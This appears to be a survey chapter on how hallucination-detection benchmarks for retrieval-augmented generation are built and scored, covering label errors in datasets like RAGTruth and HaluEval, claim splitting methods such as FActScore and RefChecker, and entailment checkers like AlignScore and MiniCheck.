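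Many of the new spans are small. One article reports that 100 people were ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the summary says "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another summary calls the plaintiff "John Doe" when his name is given as Joe Doe. Both are clearly errors. But the largest group, 39% of the 3,540 additions, is unsupported generalisations, and some of these are debatable. For example, one article calls Turkey the easiest place from which to enter Syria, and a summary's phrase "a common route" is now labelled unsupported. The original annotators may have seen such wording and accepted it, so part of the increase probably comes from a stricter standard.

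The procedure could also have raised the numbers. A language model compared its own judgements with the old labels and flagged 1,546 answers where they differed, and two of the researchers reviewed only those. The paper gives 1,546 both as the number flagged and as the number whose labels disagree with the originals. If both are correct, the reviewers never upheld an original label, which would suggest that the model's judgements influenced them. Yu and colleagues kept the original labels for the other answers after checking 70 of them and finding over 98% correct. A sample of 70 cannot rule out an error rate of 5%, and any errors that both the model and the original annotators missed would be among these answers.

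An earlier audit, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), suggests less serious problems. It examined single statements from 14 benchmarks, including 100 from RAGTruth, half of them labelled as supported. Seo and colleagues judged seven of the 100 ambiguous. After corrections, the number of supported statements was still 50, so this sample doesn't show more missed errors than false alarms. However, they had first discarded vague statements, about 42% of their collection. People then inspected only the cases where a model disagreed with the label and three other automatic checks approved the model's reasoning. This process would miss some labelling mistakes, particularly subtle ones.

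Across all 14 benchmarks, Seo and colleagues found that 6.7% of the statements were mislabelled and 9.1% were ambiguous. Correcting the mislabelled statements and removing the ambiguous ones moved MiniCheck, a specialised checker, down from second to fifth place among nine checkers. Missing labels may also have lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score when Niu and colleagues tested it as a detector. Only 47% of the answers it flagged were labelled as hallucinated, but some of the others probably contained hallucinations too.

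### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can plant errors in answers instead of searching for them. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took questions, dialogues and news articles from three existing datasets and had ChatGPT write 30,000 hallucinated outputs, 10,000 for each task. In the question-answering part, they gave ChatGPT a passage, a question and the right answer, and told it to write a plausible-sounding wrong answer. One example in the prompt changes "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT wrote two wrong versions of each item under different instructions, then picked the more plausible one. The sound answers are the right answers from the source dataset.

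Nobody checks these outputs individually. Each answer is labelled as hallucinated because the prompt asked for a hallucination. This saves annotation work, but some of the labels are wrong. Li and colleagues suggested four methods to ChatGPT, one of which was to make the answer too general or too specific. If the question is when a bridge was rebuilt, "in the 1960s" is too general, but the context supports it.

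HaluEval's planted answers are also longer than its sound ones. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports averages of 66 and 14 characters, although the instruction allowed only about five extra words. Ninety per cent of the sound answers are under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the planted ones. A rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would catch 95% of the planted errors and wrongly flag 10% of the sound answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared correct and incorrect answers from models and found that length helps somewhat to predict natural errors too. The problem with HaluEval is the size of the gap, which comes from the way the data was made.

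HaluEval also has a natural part, built from the 52,000 instructions in the Alpaca dataset. Li and colleagues sampled three ChatGPT responses to each instruction and kept the 5,000 instructions whose responses differed most. Three people labelled each answer, and 977 answers (19.5%) contained a hallucination. Most of these instructions come without a text to check against, and the annotators used search engines, so this part measures something closer to factuality.

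Researchers still plant errors in texts, and *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) defends the practice by arguing that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label, whereas the position of an inserted error is known exactly. Researchers can also plant new errors in new texts whenever models may have seen the old ones. These advantages help in testing whether a checker can catch a given kind of mistake. But a planted set cannot show how often models hallucinate, because the researcher decides how many errors it contains, and it may leave out the kinds of mistake that models actually make.

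### Labels from a model, checked by people

The errors in HalluRAG occurred naturally, but a model labelled them. For *The HalluRAG Dataset*, Ridder and Schilling (2024) wanted questions that the tested models could not answer from memory, so they collected Wikipedia sentences whose references all dated from after 22 February 2024. GPT-4o wrote a question about each sentence and copied out the words that answered it. Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B then answered each question twice, once with the relevant passage in the prompt and once with an unrelated text.

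GPT-4o compared every sentence of every answer with the passage and recorded four yes-or-no judgements: whether the sentence conflicts with the passage, whether the passage supports it, whether it contains factual information, and whether it fails to give a clear answer. A fixed table mapped each combination of judgements to "hallucinated", "not hallucinated" or "invalid". Separating the judgements makes it easier to see why a sentence got its label. It also allows the same sentence to get a different label depending on whether the prompt contained the answer.

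Ridder and Schilling compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels for 274 sentences and found six disagreements, all of which they considered debatable. This is a good result, but people checked only about 1.4% of the dataset's 19,731 labelled sentences. Later papers can make the check sound larger, as when *LUMINA* (2025) describes the labels as assigned by GPT-4o and "verified by human". The method in *CORTEX* (2026) requires a label for each token, so the paper marks every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. If the only error in a sentence is a wrong year, a detector that correctly flags only the year will seem to miss the rest of the sentence.

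HalluRAG's main safeguard is also no longer reliable for newer models. Its facts appeared after February 2024, so they were new to Llama 2, but a model trained in 2025 or 2026 may well know them. Testing a current model requires newer sentences, which the same procedure could supply.

### Twelve datasets in one format

*RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) puts 12 existing datasets from medicine, law, finance, customer support and general knowledge into a common format of question, documents and answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku wrote new answers for most of the datasets, from a prompt that did not tell the models to keep to the documents. GPT-4 then identified the sentences that the documents supported, and an answer counted as supported only if all its sentences were. The collection has about 100,000 labelled examples, some with contracts of up to 11,000 tokens.

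Friel and colleagues compared GPT-4's support labels with human ones on only one component dataset, DelucionQA, which consists of questions about a Jeep manual. The two agreed on 93% of answers. This is weak evidence that the labels are accurate for contracts or financial tables, where they look most doubtful. GPT-4 found hallucinations in about 1% of the answers in the contract dataset and the two finance datasets, compared with 16% for questions about Covid research. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku may have been that reliable with financial arithmetic, but it seems at least as likely that GPT-4 missed their mistakes.

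A checker that approves every answer would do very well on the two finance datasets, which make up nearly half of *RAGBench*. Researchers often use only a few of the component datasets. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses two and describes DelucionQA as having human labels. The original DelucionQA has human labels, but the standard labels in *RAGBench* come from GPT-4.

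### Errors that people dispute

All of these collections label disputed cases yes or no, but *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds two labels between "consistent" and "unwanted". A "benign" hallucination is clearly absent from the source, but common sense or general knowledge supports it and a reader would accept it. A "questionable" one is a hallucination to some readers and not to others. The benchmark has 750 summaries, written by ten models from 75 short passages, and each summary gets the worst label given to any of its spans.

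Most of the 11 annotators were specialists in hallucination detection, but their agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance. They then discussed their differences, though they did not have to reach agreement. After the discussion, agreement was 0.75 for the clear classes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.58 when "questionable" counted as a separate class.

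The ranking of models depends on whether the middle labels count as hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was joint third of ten when only unwanted hallucinations counted (48% of its summaries) and seventh when all three kinds did (83%). It had evidently added a lot of harmless information. Both percentages are far above its usual rate, because Bao and colleagues kept passages for which five automatic detectors disagreed about most of the summaries. Some passages had also been written to trick models, for instance by describing two unrelated people in the same profession.

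### Answers from models of 2023

Bao and colleagues built FaithBench partly because older benchmarks relied on a few outdated models. RAGTruth is a clear example, since the three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B produced 89% of its hallucinated answers. The mistakes used to train or test a detector on RAGTruth therefore come mostly from small or early open models.

Current models may make fewer of these mistakes and more of other kinds. The mixture varied even among models from the same year. Misread empty fields made up 59% of GPT-4's marked spans in data-to-text writing, but 13% of Llama 2 7B's. The prompts are also dated. According to *LettuceDetect*, the median RAGTruth example is 741 tokens long and the longest is 2,632, so the corpus contains no errors caused by losing track of a long report.

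One remedy is to collect new answers to the old prompts. Sun and colleagues collected answers from Llama 3 8B and had people label them. *LEMON* (2026) adds answers from Mistral Nemo 12B and two Qwen2.5 models, which are newer but still date from 2024. A larger Qwen2.5 model labelled these answers. A check of its labels found that most of the flagged spans were real hallucinations and that the most common mistake was to flag text that was not hallucinated, mainly in question answering and data-to-text writing. The original annotators seem to have marked too little. A newer model's hallucination rate could therefore look higher than Llama 2's on these prompts solely because the annotator changed.

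## Splitting an answer into claims and adding up the verdicts

A single verdict on a long answer doesn't show which part is wrong, and the checker may miss the error altogether. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting compound claims, strong evidence for two assertions out of three can outweigh the contradiction of the third, so that the checker approves the whole claim. Such mixtures are common. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write biographies and found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence. In 40% of the sentences, some pieces were supported and others were not.

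Researchers often split an answer into claims and check each one. This requires a program to find the claims and a rule to combine the verdicts, and either of these added steps can go wrong.

### Four units

The bridge answer from the first example can be split in four ways.

| Unit | Pieces | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | "It was rebuilt in 1968, after a fire, and carries 4,000 cars a day." | contradicted |
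| Sentence | the same text, because the answer is one sentence | contradicted |
| Short statement | "The bridge was rebuilt in 1968." / "The bridge was rebuilt after a fire." / "The bridge carries 4,000 cars a day." | supported / contradicted / not mentioned |
| Triplet | (bridge, rebuilt in, 1968) / (bridge, rebuilt after, fire) / (bridge, carries daily, 4,000 cars) | supported / contradicted / not mentioned |

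FActScore's unit is the atomic fact, which Min and colleagues define as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. InstructGPT drafted the list of facts for each biography, one group of annotators corrected the list, and another group checked each fact against Wikipedia. Checking against Wikipedia measures something close to factuality, but the method needs only a trusted source, which could equally be the text given to the model. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version that also generates facts and then validates them.

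"One piece of information" is hard to define. A program might add "The bridge was rebuilt" to the three statements above, which would raise the supported share from 1/3 to 2/4 without any change in the answer. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the splitting method.

RefChecker writes each claim as a triplet of subject, relation and object, the format that databases of facts use, to make the boundaries between claims clearer. The prompt gives a language model the question, the answer and two worked examples, and tells it to extract the triplets whether or not they are true. In one example, the whole answer is "11 years", and only the question shows that this is how long Andre Weiss spent at a university. The other example turns two sentences about Tesla's robot into seven triplets. One of them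 gives the date of the event where Tesla announced the robot, so a reader needs a second triplet to learn when the robot was announced.

### RefChecker's comparison

Hu, Ru and colleagues compared the four units on their 2,100 labelled answers, all from models released in 2023 or earlier. Seven checkers judged the pieces, and each answer received the worst verdict among its pieces. The table shows macro-F1, multiplied by 100. AlignScore and RoBERTa-NLI are small entailment models.

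| Checker | Whole answer | Sentence | Short statement | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 46.1 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 57.6 |
| RoBERTa-NLI | 44.9 | 52.0 | 50.2 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
| Claude 2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 34.6 | 41.0 |
| Average of all seven | 47.4 | 52.4 | 47.5 | 55.0 |

Checking triplets scored 7.7 points higher on average than checking whole answers. Hu, Ru and colleagues report a gain of about 10, which matches only if Claude 2 is left out. The gain was only 2.9 points for GPT-4 but 11.5 for AlignScore. Short statements did worse than sentences, which the researchers attribute partly to overlap between statements.

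Claude 2 did worse checking triplets than whole answers. It often judged a claim contradicted when the context didn't mention it, and one such mistake can decide the verdict on the whole answer. Answers in the Dolly set average about six claims. If a checker wrongly called 5% of supported claims contradicted, and its mistakes were independent, it would fail a fully supported six-claim answer 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶).

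The comparison probably favours triplets. The annotators labelled only triplets, so the correct verdict for each answer must have come from those labels. If a triplet dropped a condition that the answer got wrong, the human labels would not have reflected the error either, and a checker that found it by reading the full sentence would have been marked wrong.

### Whether splitting helps a good checker

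Later tests found less benefit from splitting. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and gave mixed results for specialised checkers, while taking two to four times as much computation. However, its inputs were already single claims, each containing only two to four facts.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) varied both the checker and the length of the text. On short claims from Wikipedia, splitting with FActScore's method raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts) from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered the stronger MiniCheck's from 80.0% to 71.1%. On ChatGPT's answers, which were about twice as long, splitting raised MiniCheck's F1 from 48.1 to 67.5. Its balanced accuracy barely changed, so the gain in F1 may mostly reflect a change in how often it labelled texts "supported".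 With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, F1 on those answers fell from 71.6 to 54.3.

Their explanation is that each claim is easier to judge than the whole text, but every extra claim is another chance for a mistake, and a strong checker gains less from easier claims. They also searched for new evidence for each claim, which adds errors that would not arise with a fixed context. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each part had its own matching evidence and a reliable verdict, but could otherwise do harm. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims about numbers into yes-or-no questions lowered performance, mainly because some questions were about side issues and misled the model.

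One response is to adapt the splitting to the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) adjusts how finely it splits texts, because a fixed policy works badly when texts vary in information density. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to split texts in ways that help the checker. Its average macro-F1 was 71.75, against 69.76 for VeriScore, a variant of FActScore that extracts only verifiable claims. Both produced about eight claims per text, so the improvement came from better claims, but two points is a small gain for a method that requires training a special model. With a strong checker, the better reason to split an answer is probably to locate and count its errors.

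### Finding the claims

Hu, Ru and colleagues measured extraction quality by precision (the share of extracted claims that match what the answer says) and recall (the share of the answer's claims that the extractor found).

| Extractor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.4% | 88.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained for the task | 90.5% | 84.8% |
| Claude 2 | 89.8% | 86.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 86.7% | 80.2% |
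| Mistral 7B, prompted only | 82.2% | 68.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers, and people checked its grades on 30 of them. They agreed with 93.7% of its precision judgements and 91.9% of its recall judgements. On this small sample, people rated Claude 2 slightly above GPT-4, while GPT-4 Turbo rated GPT-4 higher, so the order of the top models is uncertain. Training the small Mistral model on Mixtral's output made it more accurate than Mixtral by this measure. The trained Mistral model took 1.7 seconds per answer, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4.

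Low recall can make an answer look better than it is. If the extractor misses the claim about the fire, the bridge answer has no contradicted claim left. Claude 2 extracted the claims for RefChecker's human labels, and its recall suggests that the annotators never saw roughly 13% of the claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, note that inaccurate or incomplete claims compromise the fact-checking that follows, and that the field has no standard way to compare extractors.

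To evaluate the whole pipeline, Hu, Ru and colleagues calculated each answer's hallucination rate (the share of its claims that were contradicted or not mentioned) and correlated it with the rate from human labels. These are the results for the accurate-context set, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Method | Extractor and checker | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | sentences, ChatGPT | 0.40 |
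| FActScore | InstructGPT, ChatGPT | 0.28 |
| FacTool | GPT-4, GPT-4 | 0.31 |
| RefChecker | Claude 2, GPT-4 | 0.61 |
| RefChecker | GPT-4, GPT-4 | 0.59 |
| RefChecker | trained Mistral, AlignScore | 0.46 |
| RefChecker | Claude 2, RoBERTa-NLI | 0.27 |

RefChecker's lead over SelfCheckGPT is unsurprising, because SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other answers from the same model instead of with the context. FacTool is a fairer comparison, since it also splits answers into short statements and used GPT-4 for both extraction and checking, yet its correlation was only 0.31, against RefChecker's 0.59. Triplets alone don't explain RefChecker's results, though, because replacing GPT-4 with RoBERTa-NLI as the checker, while keeping the same extractor, cut the correlation from 0.61 to 0.27, slightly below FActScore's. Even a correlation of 0.61 leaves a lot of disagreement about individual answers.

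### Adding up

RefChecker's scores for a model come from these formulas:

- **Share of a verdict in one answer** = claims with that verdict / all claims in the answer.
- **Rate for the model** = the mean of those shares over all answers that contain at least one claim.
- **Abstention rate** = answers with no claims / all answers.
- **Strict rule**: the answer takes its worst verdict, where "contradicted" is worse than "not mentioned" and "not mentioned" is worse than "supported".

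Suppose that a model answers three questions about the bridge.

| Question | Answer | Supported | Contradicted | Not mentioned | Strict verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to the bridge? | "It was rebuilt in 1968, after a fire, and carries 4,000 cars a day." | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | contradicted |
| When was it rebuilt? | "In 1968." | 1 | 0 | 0 | supported |
| Who designed it? | "I can't tell from the text." | – | – | – | – |

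The model's supported rate is (1/3 + 1) / 2, or 67%. Its contradicted and not-mentioned rates are 17% each, and its abstention rate is 33%. Pooling all four claims would give a supported rate of 50%, because the longer answer would count three times as much as the short one. Under the strict rule, one of the two answers with claims fails.

RefChecker can also score each supported claim 1, each unmentioned claim 0 and each contradicted claim −1, then average the scores. The first answer gets 0, as does an answer whose claims are all unmentioned in the context.

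FActScore is the share of an answer's facts that are supported, averaged over the questions the model doesn't decline to answer. It would also give this model 67%. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether a fact is supported, that all facts matter equally, and that no parts of the source conflict or overlap. The last assumption often fails when a search returns several documents. RefChecker's annotators counted a claim as supported if at least one passage supported it, even though another might contradict it.

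The score also depends on which facts are counted in the denominator. Min and colleagues used a separate label for facts irrelevant to the request, and their published figures show that counting these facts lowers the score. PerplexityAI, which answers with the help of a search engine, scored 71.5% but would have scored about 85% without them.

Checkers that return a score between 0 and 1 allow less strict rules than taking the worst verdict. Hu, Long and Wang took the harmonic mean of the claim scores and accepted a text if the result was above 0.5. If five claims score 0.95 and the sixth scores 0.4, the text fails on its lowest score but passes on its harmonic mean, which is 0.77. If the sixth claim scores 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.24 and the text fails. A majority vote would pass the text in both cases. *CREDENCE* describes its rule as a majority vote in one passage and as a strict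 rule in another. An answer with two supported claims and one contradicted claim would pass under the first and fail under the second.

### Scoring higher by saying less

If the model in the example had also declined the first question, its supported rate would have risen from 67% to 100%, and its abstention rate from 33% to 67%. If it had answered "It was rebuilt in 1968", its supported rate would also have been 100%, and its abstention rate would have stayed at 33%. The shorter answer is an improvement if it omits only the unsupported claim about the fire, but a model can get the same score by leaving out lower-confidence details that are correct and useful.

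Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT declined 14.2% of requests for a biography and InstructGPT 0.5%. Their scores were 58.3% and 42.5%, but counting each refusal as zero would lower the scores to 50.0% and 42.3% and cut ChatGPT's lead by about half. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score. For example, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision in automatic scoring, but GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37.

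A model can also raise its supported share by padding its answer. Adding "The bridge opened, and it was later rebuilt" to the first answer gives it two more supported claims and raises the share from 1/3 to 3/5. The strict verdict doesn't change, which is an advantage of the strict rule when comparing models that write at different lengths.

### What splitting loses

A plain triplet has no place for a date or a condition. Hu, Ru and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. "The bridge closes to lorries in high winds" can become (bridge, closes to, lorries), which a checker might reject even though the original sentence is faithful. Research on databases of facts has the same problem. *VITA* (2025) works with facts that carry extra relations and the period in which they hold, and *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge*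 (2025) adds a fourth slot for time to test language models' factual knowledge. A checker could use the same format, but someone would still have to decide which conditions need a slot.

Pronouns are especially a problem in short claims. "It carries 4,000 cars a day" means little without the rest of the answer. *Molecular Facts* proposes that a claim should carry enough context to stand alone, but no more. Extra context can make a supported claim fail. For example, "the bridge that burned down was rebuilt in 1968" fails if the text doesn't support the fire, even if the year is right. The paper's method prompts a model to identify what is ambiguous and then to rewrite the claim. *DnDScore* (2024) combines splitting and rewriting in one prompt.

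Hu, Long and Wang found that splitting methods tended to fail in different ways. FActScore often split text too finely and produced vague claims, such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations" from a text about a fighter jet. VeriScore left that sentence out. When the researchers fed such errors back to the model and had it revise FActScore's claims, balanced accuracy on ChatGPT's answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. The same checker had reached 65.3% without any splitting, so most of the gain only recovered accuracy that splitting had lost.

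Wording each claim better doesn't help when the error lies in how the claims fit together. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took summaries of books and television episodes, shuffled the events and had a model rewrite them as a continuous story. Every event still came from the source, but the new order implied false causes. FActScore's AUC was 50.5 out of 100, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o-mini reached 64.2 when given the whole text at once.

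Their alternative, DoveScore, also checks the order of events. Suppose a context says a bridge opened, a flood damaged it and engineers rebuilt it, but the answer puts the flood after the rebuilding. FActScore gives the answer 100% because all three events are supported, while DoveScore gives it 67% because one of the three pairs of events is in the wrong order. In the experiment, DoveScore reached an AUC of 65.3, a large improvement on FActScore but only one point above GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. A current model would probably do better at judging the whole text, but a stronger checker would not help FActScore catch this kind of error, because each separate fact is supported.

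### Checking the reasoning step by step

*GRACE*, from June 2026, checks each step that a model writes on the way to its answer. A model asked whether the bridge was rebuilt before 1970 might write "A fire destroyed it in 1968", then "It was rebuilt that year", and conclude "Yes". The first step contradicts the context, but a check of only the final answer would miss this because the conclusion is right.

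The test set has 437 reasoning traces from ten models, with 2,044 steps in total. Some questions require combining facts from several passages, and others come from logic exams. Pairs of annotators labelled every step, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.82. Among traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. The test set consists of traces on which three automatic judges disagreed, so this percentage may not hold for ordinary output.

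*GRACE* sorts errors into eight types, four for handling evidence and four for reasoning. Several, such as reversing cause and effect or drawing a conclusion stronger than the premises allow, are hard to express as a triplet. Another type is claiming that information is missing when the context contains it. If the context gives the date of the rebuilding but a model answers "The text doesn't give a date", RefChecker may extract no claims and count the answer as an abstention, while *GRACE* counts it as an error.

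The best model tested as a checker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, detected unfaithful steps with an F1 of 81.5, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 78.5 and the open-weight Gemma 4 31B at 77.5. Naming the type of error was harder, and Gemini scored 72.1 on it. Whether splitting helped depended on the model. Gemma's score fell from 77.5 when it labelled all the steps in one pass to 67.3 when it judged them one at a time with only the earlier steps in view, but Qwen3.5 27B's rose slightly, from 74.6 to 75.6.

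## Checking claims with entailment models

After a program splits an answer into claims, an entailment model, usually with a few hundred million parameters, can check each claim using little compute. It takes the supplied context as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral that add up to 1.

Suppose the context is "The bridge opened in 1931 and was rebuilt in 1968 after a flood" and the claim is that the bridge was rebuilt after a fire. An entailment model might return 0.04 for entailment, 0.90 for contradiction and 0.06 for neutral, so its verdict is "contradicted". The model outputs only these scores, without an explanation.

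Early attempts to check summaries with these models failed. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, cite a test in which ready-made entailment models separated consistent from inconsistent summaries with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The researchers blamed a mismatch in length, since the models had been trained on pairs of single sentences but a news article can have 50 or more.

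### Cutting up the context

Laban and colleagues give an example in which an entailment model scores a summary highly even though the document does not support its last sentence. The document has four sentences and the summary has three. When the model compared the two texts whole, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91. When it compared each summary sentence with each document sentence, the best matches for the first two summary sentences scored 0.98 and 0.99, but the best match for the third scored 0.04.

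Most later methods use some version of their formula:

- **Support for a claim** = the highest entailment probability that any chunk of the context gives it.
- **Score for the answer** = the average of those values over all claims, or the lowest of them.

Suppose the context about the bridge has a second chunk, "Lorries pay a toll of £5 to cross." These entailment probabilities are invented.

| Claim | First chunk | Second chunk | Best support |
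|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge was rebuilt in 1968. | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| The bridge was rebuilt after a fire. | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| The bridge carries 4,000 cars a day. | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The average is 0.36 and the minimum is 0.04, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the answer fails under either rule. If the model had correctly written "flood" and that claim had scored 0.95, the average would rise to 0.66 and the answer would pass, even though the traffic figure would still be unsupported. The minimum would be 0.07, so the answer would still fail under that rule, but the minimum is as sensitive to a single mistake as the strict rule is.

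Taking only the best chunk's score can also miss evidence that is spread over several chunks. If one chunk gives a bridge's opening date and another the date it was rebuilt, neither alone supports "the bridge was 37 years old when it was rebuilt". More chunks also mean more chances of false support. If each of 30 chunks had an independent 2% chance of wrongly appearing to support a claim, an unsupported claim would pass 45% of the time (1 − 0.98³⁰). Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version that uses the whole distribution of scores for each summary sentence instead of only the highest. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six summary datasets, five points above earlier methods.

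Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, show how much the handling of long texts matters. They tested an entailment model with 184 million parameters on HaluEval's summaries, whose errors are planted. The median source document had 3,458 characters.

| What the model read | AUC |
|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 0.507 |
| First 800 characters | 0.567 |
| First 1,600 characters | 0.629 |
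| First 3,200 characters | 0.577 |
| All of it in chunks, minimum over summary sentences | 0.633 |
| All of it in chunks, average over summary sentences | 0.683 |

Giving the model more text helped until the text exceeded the 512 tokens that the model was configured for. Splitting the document worked better than any single pass but took about 20 times as many calls to the model. The average score beat the minimum, which is a little surprising because one false sentence is enough to make a summary unfaithful. The minimum is probably affected more by the classifier's mistakes, although it gave a slightly higher F1 (0.648 against 0.623).

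### AlignScore and LIM-RA

AlignScore, from 2023, keeps the chunking but trains the classifier on much more varied data. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes the design. AlignScore's developers took datasets from seven tasks: entailment, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase, text similarity, information retrieval and summarisation. They converted each example into a context, a claim and a label, which was yes or no, one of the three verdicts, or a number from 0 to 1, depending on the dataset. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model that reads text but does not generate it, on 4.7 million of these examples. To score an answer, AlignScore splits the context into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences, scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps the sentence's highest score,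 and averages these scores across the answer.

Automatically converting so much data introduced errors. Many question-answering datasets contain only correct answers, so AlignScore's developers created wrong ones by removing the right answer from a passage and having another model fill the gap. Sometimes the model filled in the right answer, and the example trained AlignScore to reject a supported claim.

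Wang and colleagues filtered out false answers that closely resembled the true ones, dropped four datasets that didn't help, and kept only contexts under 512 tokens. They also no longer converted questions and answers into statements but joined each question to its answer, because the conversion program often wrote bad statements. They trained a newer model, DeBERTa, on 452,000 examples, about 10% of AlignScore's total.

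Wang and colleagues had also noticed that AlignScore was unreliable with names and numbers. Given a text about Archduchess Marie Louise, it scored a claim about "Mari Louze" at 0.97. Given a text about mountains of "about 2,000 ft", it scored a claim with the height written as "2000 ft" at 0.02. They therefore had Mistral 7B misspell names, change numbers and rewrite numbers in other forms, and added these examples to the training data. The resulting model, LIM-RA, scored the two claims at 0.44 and 0.86.

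LIM-RA's average AUC across four groups of test sets was 83.1 out of 100, compared with 79.6 for AlignScore. One new group contained seven datasets of language-model responses, including HaluEval's summaries and short biographies by ChatGPT. LIM-RA scored 73.2 on this group and AlignScore scored 68.5. Both did poorly on one set of claims about academic papers of up to 16,000 tokens, where LIM-RA scored 60.7.

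Much of LIM-RA's improvement over AlignScore came from a better starting model, although the paper's title suggests that using less data caused it. When Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, AlignScore's base model, on the smaller and cleaner data, the average over three of the groups rose only from 83.2 to 84.1. A DeBERTa model already trained on ordinary entailment data scored 82.1 with no further training, and LIM-RA scored 86.4. RoBERTa did best with 1.6 million examples, so 10% is not the best amount for every model. Still, nine tenths of AlignScore's data evidently added very little.

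### MiniCheck and claims with several facts

A sentence can combine facts whose evidence is in different parts of a document. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a radio discussion about airline delays. One speaker reports that airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they say they can't control. An expert replies that he understands about the weather but that labour problems are the airlines' responsibility. A summary says that airlines consider both beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert disagrees only about labour, and a checker has to combine several remarks to detect the error.

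Existing entailment data contained few such cases, so the researchers used GPT-4 to create more. One of their two procedures starts from a claim, such as "The bridge was rebuilt in 1968 after a flood."

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts, here the date and the flood.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the date, they might be "The rebuilding took place in the mayor's second year" and "The mayor took office in 1967".
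3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence left out. If the remaining material no longer supports that fact, the claim gets the label "unsupported".

The two documents are nearly identical, so the model has to learn to look for each fact instead of judging by topic or shared words. The other procedure starts from real documents, has GPT-4 summarise a part, and removes one sentence at a time to see which facts lose their support.

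These methods produced only 14,000 examples. Adding them to AlignScore's training raised its average balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 72.7% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten human-labelled datasets. The base model did not change, so the new data clearly caused this improvement. The best version of MiniCheck used a larger base model, with 770 million parameters, and added 21,000 examples from a standard entailment dataset. It scored 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. The GPT-4 score and the price are now outdated, but the design of the training data is less so.

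MiniCheck labels a claim either supported or unsupported. Its training combined "contradicted" and "not mentioned" into the unsupported label because contradictions were rare in the benchmark. The two labels are enough to flag an answer, but they don't show an editor whether to correct a detail or look for a source.

### Labelling words instead of claims

*LettuceDetect* (2025) checks the answer token by token instead of splitting it into claims. It takes the context, question and answer as one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens and estimates the probability that each answer token is hallucinated. It then joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a flagged span. Its base model, ModernBERT, was designed for long inputs, so RAGTruth's texts fit without chunking. Unlike earlier detectors of this type, it was trained only on the spans that people marked in RAGTruth, without any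 entailment data.

In one RAGTruth answer about statistics, the third quartile "splits the highest 75% of the data", but in the source passage it splits the lowest 75%, or the highest 25%. The annotators marked only the words "highest 75%". A token-level detector can also mark only those words, and because it doesn't rewrite the sentence as a claim, it can't lose the error in that step.

The larger version has 396 million parameters. These are its F1 scores on RAGTruth, multiplied by 100, for deciding whether an answer contains any hallucination and for finding the marked characters.

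| Task | Whole answer | Marked characters |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 70.2 | 64.4 |
| Data-to-text writing | 88.5 | 60.0 |
| News summaries | 59.7 | 44.6 |
| All | 79.2 | 58.9 |

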